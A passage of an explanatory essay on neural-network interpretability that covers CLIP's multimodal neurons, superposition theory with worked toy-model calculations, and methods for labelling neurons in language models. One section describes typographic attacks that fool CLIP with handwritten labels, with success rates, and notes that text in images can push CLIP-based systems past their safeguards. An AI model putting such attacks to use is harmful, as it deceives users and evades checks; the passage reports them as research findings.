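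Feucht finds the comparison "a little bit weird" for two other reasons. First, the human findings are disputed, and Gabriel Kreiman, who co-authored the 2005 paper, now doubts this line of work. Second, CLIP has to relate images to general ideas to match them with captions, so it isn't surprising that it represents such ideas somewhere. Feucht does find it surprising that some of them end up in a single neuron.

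Later work suggests that such neurons can form without joint training on images and text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image model trained without text. They left GPT-J's weights unchanged and trained one added layer between the two models to turn images into descriptions. One of GPT-J's MLP neurons, unit 9058 in layer 12, was most active on pictures containing water, and it promotes words such as "swim", "fishes" and "Aqua". The added layer learned from pairs of images and text, but the neuron itself came from GPT-J's earlier training on text alone.

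### One idea, or two that overlap

Unlike the cat and car neuron, the Spider-Man neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated but are linked by a single idea. Feature visualization, the basis for calling the cat and car neuron mixed, can't tell the two cases apart by itself, because the images for a CLIP neuron can also look unrelated, such as a face and a word. The Spider-Man neuron is a neuron for one concept because of a fact about the world, namely that the costume, the comics and the name belong to the same character.

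CLIP's text encoder allows a check on neuron labels that depends less on the observer's imagination. Goh and colleagues searched for the text that best matched a given neuron, changing it step by step to improve the match. The search produced strings containing "smile" and "happiness" for the happiness neuron, and "inmate" and "corrections" for an imprisonment neuron. Much of the text was gibberish, and the published examples are hand-picked, but they support the labels the team had chosen from pictures.

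Some neurons fall in between, and Goh and colleagues call them "conjoined". One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The concepts have little to do with each other, but they seem to overlap superficially in one respect, here spelling, and the neuron's responses extend from that overlap to several concepts. "Philadelphia" and "Philip" begin with the same letters, and "actor" and "velociraptor" end with the same three.

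If the Philip neuron did develop this way, it would first have responded to pictures of the letters "Phil" and only later to other things associated with the city, the country or the name. The team considered three possible reasons why such concepts might share a neuron:

- The overlap might be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet distinguish the two concepts in that facet.
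- The model might still confuse them in some cases, for instance when the letters are very large.
- Putting them together might save neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

They couldn't rule out coincidence either, because each concept has so many facets that some pairs will overlap by chance. Testing the idea properly would have meant following a neuron through training, which they didn't do. Cammarata, a co-author, returned to the idea in 2026 and made it the basis of recursive generalization, a general account of mixed neurons.

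### An apple labelled "iPod"

If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing the name on something else might activate it. Goh and colleagues tested this with household objects and handwritten labels. CLIP classified a plain Granny Smith apple correctly with high probability. When a note reading "iPod" was attached, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with an even higher probability (Fall, 2021, *Apple's New iPod?*). For an edited photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" printed across it eight times, CLIP gave a probability of 95.5% to iPod and 0.2% to meerkat.

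The team named these typographic attacks. The paper's credits say that Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed them after the discovery that the model was using text to classify images. Examining the neurons then suggested what to write. For instance, a "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. Gizmodo reported that in a simple classifier built on CLIP's neurons, "piggy bank" was a combination of this neuron and one for dolls and toys. Anything that activates the finance neuron should therefore make "piggy bank" more likely, and a photograph of a poodle with dollar signs drawn over it was indeed classified as a piggy bank.

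To measure how often the attack works, the team printed text in the same eight places on 1,000 images. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's top choice changed to the intended class. Without added text, the classifier got 74.2% of the images right.

| Text added | Intended class | Source of the idea | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | examining neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
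| shark | great white shark | searching class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | examining neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | examining neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

All the attacks found by examining neurons worked on a substantial share of images, using text that doesn't appear in the name of the class. This is a success for reading neurons, because a search through class names would not have turned up "meow". The neurons were less useful for predicting how well an attack would work. "Shark", which came from the list of class names, worked better than two of the three attacks that came from neurons. The neuron behind the most successful attack responds to necklaces as well as rubbish.

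*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* doesn't report what happens to the attack when the finance neuron is switched off. The dollar signs presumably activate other neurons too, so it's unclear how much of the effect depends on this one.

The apple result also doesn't establish that CLIP failed to represent the fruit. The classifier had to choose one of a thousand class names, which didn't include "apple with a note on it", and the picture did contain the word "iPod". CLIP may well have represented both the fruit and the note, with the note counting for more in the final score.

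Adding text to an image doesn't always change CLIP's classification. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) repeated the attack with an apple labelled "bee", which CLIP classified as a bee with over 98% confidence. Adding the word "bike" in small text to a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer, while larger text did. These were individual examples, so they don't indicate how often each variation works.

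CLIP was also vulnerable to older kinds of attack. *Pixels still beat text* reports that slight changes to a picture's pixels easily switched the model's answer, though the picture looked much the same to a person. Calculating those changes requires a computer and access to the model, whereas a typographic attack requires a pen and a guess about which words the model associates with a class.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced how text in an image influences CLIP models that use transformers for images. In the later half of the layers, the team found specialised attention heads that pick up written text and pass it to the token the model uses to represent the whole image. They then built a defence on this finding. The attack on these models therefore depends on how information about text moves through the network, which a list of what each neuron responds to would not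 have revealed. The attack also matters more now because other systems build on CLIP. Hufe and colleagues note that text in an image can lead such systems to produce malicious content or get around their safeguards.

### Harmful associations

Some neurons link groups of people with concepts that stereotype or demean them. OpenAI lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. Another fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, a confusion that had already caused offensive labels in other companies' photo software.

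CLIP's link between terrorism and Islam extends beyond one neuron. Goh and colleagues turned words into pictures, recorded the whole layer's activations for each, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. They then compared words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they have no overall relation. For "terrorist", the closest word that didn't itself contain "terror" was "Muslims", at 0.52. Without the subtraction, "terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, mostly because both are pictures of black text on a white background.

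A neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't necessarily make a model's output prejudiced. Goh and colleagues give the example of a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and might help CLIP match hateful images with captions that argue against them. Some of the neurons they found when tracing emotion words are more worrying. An image matched "I feel pressured" better if it activated a neuron for Asian culture, and "I feel confident" better if it activated one for overweight people. These results come from the weights CLIP uses to match images with sentences, so they are more direct evidence of biased output than a list of what each neuron responds to.

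## The theory of superposition, from 2022

Olah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that networks represent cars and dogs in the same neurons to save neurons, and the CLIP team considered the same explanation for the Philip neuron. Neither group had shown that a network can store more features than it has dimensions and still recover them. This is hard to show in a real network, because nobody has a list of the features it contains. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by inventing the features and training very small networks to store them.

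### A network small enough to check by hand

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is either absent, which counts as zero, or present with a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the original:

hidden = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀ × hidden + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction in the hidden space. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to write it. The bias b adds a fixed number to each output. Two features whose directions are at right angles don't affect each other's outputs. If their directions overlap, part of one feature shows up in the output for the other, an error called interference.

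Training reduces the following sum, taken over all inputs and features:

loss = sum of importance × (true strength − output)²

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest, but adding the ReLU makes the best solution depend on how often the features occur.

The smallest case has two features, A and B, and one hidden number. The network can use the number for A alone, or it can store A as a positive number and B as a negative one. If only A is present, at strength 0.8, the hidden number is 0.8. The outputs are 0.8 for A and zero for B, because ReLU changes B's −0.8 to zero. B on its own works the same way with the signs reversed. If both are present, they partly cancel. With A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, the hidden number is 0.5, so the network outputs 0.5 for A and zero for B.

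Suppose that A and B are equally important and that each is present with probability p, independently of the other. The average losses are then

- dropping B: p/3 − p²/4
- sharing the number: p²/3

If each feature is present 5% of the time, dropping B gives an error of 0.016 and sharing gives an error of 0.0008. If both are always present, the errors are 0.083 for dropping B and 0.333 for sharing. The two options are equally good when each feature is present 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. If B is only a tenth as important as A, sharing is better only below 16%, because it adds errors on A to store a much less important feature.

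At the crossing point, the best arrangement changes abruptly even though p changes gradually. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They calculated where it should happen for different levels of rarity and importance, trained ten networks at each setting, and found a similarly sharp boundary.

Catastrophe theory is the mathematics of such jumps, in which a small change in conditions moves a system to a very different state. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, Ashour applied it and tools from statistical mechanics to toy models. The abstract describes a first-principles account of mixed neurons and strategies for reducing or exploiting the mixing, but it gives no specific result. It is therefore hard to judge how much the theory adds to the simpler calculation of where two loss curves cross.

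### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two hidden numbers, with each feature present 5% of the time. The network represented each feature as a direction, and the five directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart.

A pentagon can be worked out by hand. Let q be the squared length of each direction and b the bias. A feature at full strength should come back as 1, and its neighbours should come back as 0:

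q + b = 1

q × cos 72° + b = 0

Since cos 72° is 0.309, q is 1.447 and b is −0.447. A feature therefore adds 0.447 to the output of each neighbour before the bias, which the bias exactly cancels. It adds −1.171 to the outputs of the two features further away, and ReLU turns those into zero. With the features labelled A to E around the circle, the outputs are:

| Present at full strength | A | B | C | D | E |
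|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, but when two neighbours are present it returns both too strongly. It does much worse in the last row, where it outputs zero for A and C, which are present, and a positive value for B, which is absent. A's value before the ReLU is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the same happens to C. B gets 0.447 from each of them, and the bias cancels only one of these, so its output is 0.447.

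This is tolerable if it is rare. If each feature is present 5% of the time, about 2.3% of inputs contain two or more features, which is a tenth of the inputs that contain any. If each were present half the time, 84% of the inputs that contain any features would contain at least two, and the pentagon would be a very poor choice.

Even when only one feature is active, the network reproduces it exactly only at full strength. At strength 0.5, the output is 0.5 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0.276. A trained network must handle every strength between 0 and 1, so its length and bias are a compromise. Elhage and colleagues describe the negative bias in their trained pentagons as slight.

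The two hidden units look like this from the outside:

| Hidden unit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20 | 0.37 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0 | 1.14 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.14 |

The first unit responds to all five features and the second to four. The network has a separate direction for every feature, but someone who studied either unit alone would call it polysemantic and would find no common theme in its top-activating examples.

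This example is an imperfect explanation of mixed neurons because nothing in the hidden layer singles out the two units. Rotating the whole pentagon changes both rows of the table without changing any output. In this respect, the hidden layer is more like a residual stream than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks with a ReLU on each hidden unit, including one case with ten features and five neurons. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became rarer, neurons began to represent more than one, and some networks contained both single-feature and mixed neurons.

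That version also has a weakness, because the hidden ReLU isn't useful for copying a list. Where possible, training adjusts the weights so that the ReLU has no effect. A third version instead had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which makes the ReLU useful because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues report that, at least in such simple cases, networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

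### Larger toy networks

With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features organised themselves into many small groups. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

share of feature i = (squared length of i's direction) / (sum of the squared projections of all directions onto i's)

For a feature in the pentagon, its own direction contributes 1 to the denominator (after dividing through by q), its two neighbours contribute 0.095 each, and the other two features contribute 0.655 each. The share is therefore 1 / 2.5 = 2/5, as expected for five features in two dimensions. Shares in the trained networks tended to take particular values like this one, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

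Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" of real networks, and I think their own results support that suspicion. When they made one of the five features much rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the fifth feature was dropped. Real features differ a lot in how often they occur. They also occur together, while the basic toy model draws each one independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most work on superposition has assumed rare, uncorrelated features.

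Elhage and colleagues did test some correlated features. Features that tended to appear together had directions at right angles where there was room. Features that never appeared together tended to share dimensions, with a preference for opposite directions. This agrees with Olah and colleagues' explanation for the car signal in InceptionV1's dog neurons. It also gives researchers a way to test the theory, because it predicts which features should end up mixed.

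An attacker can also exploit interference, because small changes to many other features can add up to a large error in one. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. It is unclear whether this explains much about attacks on real networks, because there are good explanations that don't involve superposition.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) used the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. In a narrow network, some features got a direction and others got practically none, although the features were all alike. The share with a direction rose smoothly to 100% as the network became wider, so the change that was abrupt with two or three features is gradual with thousands. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

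The width needed to represent everything grew roughly as

E × log(n / E)

where E is the average number of features present at once. For 50 out of 10,000 this comes to about 265, up to a constant factor. Above that width, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1 / width.

### Why so many directions fit

In a space with m dimensions, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, their number can grow exponentially with m.

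To see why, suppose each direction is a vector of m entries, each +1/√m or −1/√m at random. Every direction then has length 1. The overlap between two of them is the average of m random signs, which is usually close to zero when m is large. The probability that its absolute value exceeds a limit ε is at most 2e^(−ε²m/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs. If N is below e^(ε²m/4), the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than one, so at least one choice of N directions must have no such pairs.

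For overlaps of at most 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, because doubling the dimensions squares the guaranteed number of directions. In 1,000 dimensions, the same formula guarantees only 12, which is useless because 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states the result as exp(m) almost-orthogonal vectors in m dimensions, a convenient shorthand that omits how strongly the number depends on the allowed overlap.

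Reading the features back is harder than fitting their directions in, because small overlaps add up when many features are present. If k features are present at strength 1 in m dimensions, their combined interference on another feature is typically about √(k/m). In 4,096 dimensions, 50 features cause an error of about 0.11, and 1,000 cause about 0.49. The main limit is therefore the number of features present at once, rather than the total number. The formula of Guo and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, since with E fixed, the number of features a network can represent grows exponentially with its width.

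### Mixed neurons without superposition

If a network has more features than neurons and each feature has its own direction, some neurons have to be mixed. But mixed neurons can also arise in a network that has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The features might not line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent features A and B with activations (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features' directions would be at right angles, so they wouldn't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this kind of rotation as one alternative to superposition. The nonlinearity creates some pressure during training for features to line up with neurons, but the pressure is weak if A and B rarely occur together. The AlexNet experiment of Bau and colleagues is evidence against wholesale rotation, but it is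 compatible with smaller rotations within groups of neurons.

Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers using

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Some of these neurons respond when x is large and also when y is large. If x and y measure unrelated things, the neurons look polysemantic, although the network is handling two quantities and has no shortage of space. One could also say that x + y is the real feature, in which case the neuron only looks mixed because the researcher started from the wrong list.

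Features might also not be directions. A network can number eight unrelated objects from 0 to 7 and store each number in three neurons as binary digits. The first neuron then fires for objects 4, 5, 6 and 7, which have nothing in common. There are more objects than neurons, but this isn't superposition in the toy model's sense, where the network represents two features together by adding their directions. Here, adding the patterns for objects 1 and 4 (001 and 100) gives the pattern for object 5 (101), so the neurons can't represent objects 1 and 4 together.

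It's unclear how much trained networks use codes like this, but there is evidence that directions in language models don't always work as simply as the toy model assumes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have odd effects, so they may put the model in states that ordinary text never produces. I take them as evidence against assuming that every direction has one meaning at every strength, but not as evidence that most features work this way.

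#### Features that collide by chance

The remaining explanation is that neurons become mixed by accident during training. A network starts with random weights, so each feature begins slightly more strongly connected to some neurons than to others. If training then strengthens the largest connection and weakens the rest, the feature ends up on one neuron. Two features whose largest connections are to the same neuron may both stay there. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that in a toy model close to that of Elhage and colleagues, a constant fraction of such collisions produced mixed neurons, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

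Collisions are surprisingly common, for the same reason that shared birthdays are. With n features and m neurons, about n²/(2m) pairs of features are expected to share a favourite neuron. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even with ten neurons per feature. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights or activations) and noise can also push several features onto one neuron early on, and training then reinforces the overlap.

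Whether neurons are mixed by accident or through superposition has practical consequences. Separating the features should reduce performance if the neurons are mixed because the network lacks the space to keep them apart, but it might not if the mixing is accidental. If the mixing is accidental, the features that share a neuron should also vary from one random start to the next, while superposition should favour pairs that rarely occur together. Both could happen in the same network, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

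### From toy networks to transformers

The case for superposition is strongest in the residual stream, because so many things have to pass through it. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives the example of a trained one-layer transformer. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, but its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

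The researchers calculated how strongly each input token directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. For the token "IN", the largest of these direct weights favoured "utions". In the whole training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse. There would be no reason for training to produce such a weight if it could set every connection separately. The weight is probably a side effect of representing thousands of tokens in only 256 dimensions.

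It does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. By the researchers' measure, its effect on the output was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from the same token. After rewriting the model as direct connections between tokens, learned features and outputs, they could remove the least effective 70% of those connections with hardly any loss of accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence of interference in a real but tiny language model. However, it concerns the stream and provides little evidence about whether individual MLP neurons are in superposition.

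#### The argument against superposition in neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. The toy model compresses its features once and reads them back once. A transformer has dozens of layers, and if each one computed with overlapping features, it would take in the errors of earlier layers and add its own. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* gives some evidence that computing this way is hard. It re-examined a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. The network's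 advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task, and vanished without it.

One failed example doesn't prove that it can't be done. *Spectral Superposition* cites a result by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m′ outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. For 10,000 outputs this is around 300, ignoring constants. This is a lower limit, so 300 neurons may not be enough, and training may not find a solution even if one exists. But the result doesn't rule out using far fewer neurons than outputs.

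Linsefors's second reason, which I find the most convincing of the four, is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons of a single layer do. A transformer with 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 entries and MLP layers four times as wide has about 524,000 neurons, or 128 for each entry in the stream. They all write to the stream, so their output vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has only one meaning. The neurons of a single layer don't have this bottleneck, because they only have to hold what that layer computes.

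Some need for superposition may remain, however. Language models store many facts, and the MLP layers seem to hold a large part of them. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP that stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate, and cites earlier work finding that language models come close to it. For a million facts, log F is about 20 in base 2, so a neuron with 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights could account for about 400 facts, up to a constant factor.

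This looks like strong evidence for superposition, but only if each fact counts as a feature. A network could also store a fact in a combination of neurons that each have a broader meaning. 100 such neurons form 4,950 possible pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. For example, the model might determine which sport someone plays by adding up contributions from neurons for a country, a decade and a kind of name. I think much of the disagreement is about what to count as a feature.

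The third reason is that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile, because a network would need extra neurons to clean up the interference, and superposition was supposed to save neurons. Experiments would have to show how this tradeoff works out in a real model. The toy networks corrected some errors with almost no extra resources, because a negative bias removes small errors, but this worked well only when few features were present.

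The last reason comes from VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that breaks a model's weights into simpler components. It found fewer MLP components in use than there were MLP neurons, while one would expect more components than neurons if a layer were in superposition. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the method finds everything, because the count would also be low if VPD missed rare mechanisms or merged several of them into one component.

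Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't settle the matter either, because Linsefors's view and superposition predict similar results. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

### Training networks not to mix

Another way to test the theory is to discourage mixing during training and see what it costs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this a few months before the toy models by changing the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. Their function, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

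SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. Each value is then multiplied by its share. If four neurons have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first value becomes about 3.8. If all four have the value 1, each becomes 0.25. A feature that relies on one neuron therefore stays almost the same, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks.

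To see whether this made neurons easier to read, evaluators looked at about 20 text excerpts that strongly activated each neuron. They had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were readable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

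With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales the whole layer's activations, after SoLU brought performance back to normal. But rescaling can enlarge the spread-out features that SoLU had shrunk. The team sorted around a thousand examples by hand for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word after the rescaling than before it.

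So the network may still have had mixed features, but in small activations, where someone looking at top examples would miss them. Elhage and colleagues took the results as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when mixing was suppressed and recovered when mixing could return. This seems reasonable, though they had added the LayerNorm to make training work better, which may explain some of the recovery. They also later became more pessimistic about their measure of readability, since a neuron with one meaning at high activations may have several at lower ones.

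In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. A neuron can still respond to unrelated concepts, but it has fewer inputs through which they could reach it. For several simple tasks, the team removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need. The small circuits that remained were often made of neurons with recognisable meanings and connections that were easy to follow.

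At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to understand but less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have. The loss of capability is only weak evidence that mixing saves space, because removing most of a network's connections would probably make it less capable whether or not its neurons were mixed.

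## Mixed neurons in language models, and how the tests for them mislead, 2021 to 2026

Language models trained in the ordinary way also have neurons with no obvious theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a transformer with a single layer and only 512 MLP neurons. It fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Another neuron in the same model responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

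To find out how typical such neurons are, a member of the team, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample of units. Some were neurons and others were directions from a dictionary the team had trained on the same layer, and Jermyn didn't know which were which. For each unit, Jermyn formed a hypothesis about what it represented and then gave

- up to 3 points for confidence in the hypothesis
- up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it
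- up to 3 for how well it fitted the tokens whose scores the unit raises, plus 1 if any misfits had clearly smaller effects
- up to 3 for how specific it was

The maximum score is 14, because a unit that gets full marks for the tokens it raises has no misfits and so can't get the extra point. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

Jermyn saw examples from 11 equally wide bands between zero and each unit's highest activation. Bricken and colleagues chose this design because many mixed neurons seem to respond to a single concept when someone sees only their strongest responses. The evaluators in the SoLU study saw only strong responses, and they judged about 35% of the neurons in most of the ordinary models readable. The two studies also used different models, so the stricter test may explain only part of the gap between their results.

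A score of 0 doesn't establish that a neuron is mixed. The neuron may respond to one thing that people don't recognise or would need more time to work out. But an automated check also gave poor results. Anthropic's language model Claude used a written description of each neuron to predict whether the neuron raised the score of a given token. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

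Bricken and colleagues found that the layer's small number of neurons can't fully explain why they are mixed. They trained other models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still mixed.

Training can favour a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. Suppose that four unrelated situations, A to D, are equally common and each has a different correct next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give A's token a probability of 1, but it has to split its probability equally among three tokens in the other situations, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model splits its probability equally between two tokens in every situation, and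 the average loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

### Searching for neurons that match a feature

Researchers can also start from a feature and look for neurons that respond to it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, did this for more than 100 features in seven models from the open Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. A sparse probe may use only k neurons:

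score = w₁ × activation₁ + … + wₖ × activationₖ + b

To look for a French neuron, for example, researchers collected parliamentary texts in several languages and averaged each neuron's activation over each text. They kept the neurons whose averages differed most between French and the other languages, fitted a classifier to the best k of them, and tested it on new texts. With k = 1, the method picks out the single neuron that best identifies French.

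They measured success with precision, the share of texts the probe calls French that are French, and recall, the share of French texts it identifies. A neuron with high recall and low precision may respond to something broader than the feature, or to both the feature and unrelated things. One with high precision and low recall may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

The French neuron, one of the cleanest cases, was active almost only on French tokens. Fixing it at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, fixing one such neuron at zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so it may well have others that help with French.

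Even this neuron fires on French names in text that isn't French. Gurnee and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. A random sample would almost certainly miss a second meaning that appears only a few times in billions of tokens.

#### Two words that need three neurons

Two-word compounds gave a very different result. "Social security" means something other than "social" plus "security", so a model has to recognise the pair as a unit. For each of 21 compounds, the team found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For instance, a neuron that detects "prime factors" also fires within "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant".

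The model can still recognise the compound by combining several of these neurons. In one layer, three neurons all respond to "social security", but each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly. The following made-up activations show how this can work:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| unrelated phrase P | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
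| unrelated phrase Q | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Neuron 1 fires most strongly for P and neuron 2 for Q, but their activations add up to more than 5 only for "social security". Gurnee and colleagues report that the sum for the real neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

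Word pairs are well suited to superposition because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs never interfere directly. The weights in the Pythia models also fit this explanation. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers combine large input weights with large negative biases, and superposition in the toy models relied on negative biases to remove small errors. At least for early layers, this counts against Linsefors's expectation that MLP neurons don't use superposition.

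A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" by combining neurons that each respond only to living people, only to women or only to football. The argument for superposition is stronger for "social security" because its three neurons also respond to many other phrases.

#### A nearly perfect score for half the story

Probes can also make a neuron look more specific to one concept than it is. In one test, a neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95 out of 1. But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and most of the others were on section headings.

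This can happen when the thing being tested is rare. Suppose a collection has 1,000 title tokens and a million others, and a neuron fires on all the title tokens and 1,500 of the others. A test with the 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random others would probably contain only one or two of these false alarms, so the neuron would look nearly perfect. In the whole collection, only 40% of the neuron's activations would be on titles.

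### Using GPT-4 to explain every neuron

Scoring neurons by hand is slow, and a probe requires labelled data for every feature. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work. They had GPT-4 write and test an explanation for every one of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

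1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, take the five excerpts with the highest activations.
3. Show them to GPT-4, with the activation next to each token, and have it write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some new excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
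5. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, which published the work, said explanations that scored this high accounted for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour, but that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Scores tended to be lower in deeper layers.

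A low score can mean that the neuron is mixed, that the explanation was poor or that GPT-4 was bad at predicting activations from it. OpenAI reported that humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Lee and colleagues tried simpler ways of presenting the excerpts to the model that writes the explanations. When that model was the weaker GPT-3.5, one of these raised the average score on the same random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the presentation made no clear difference.

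The scores also depend on which excerpts are used in the test. The Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, describe the scores as generally quite low, but more encouraging when the test combines excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. Such a test mostly measures whether an explanation can be used to distinguish large activations from zero.

#### Why a high score can also mislead

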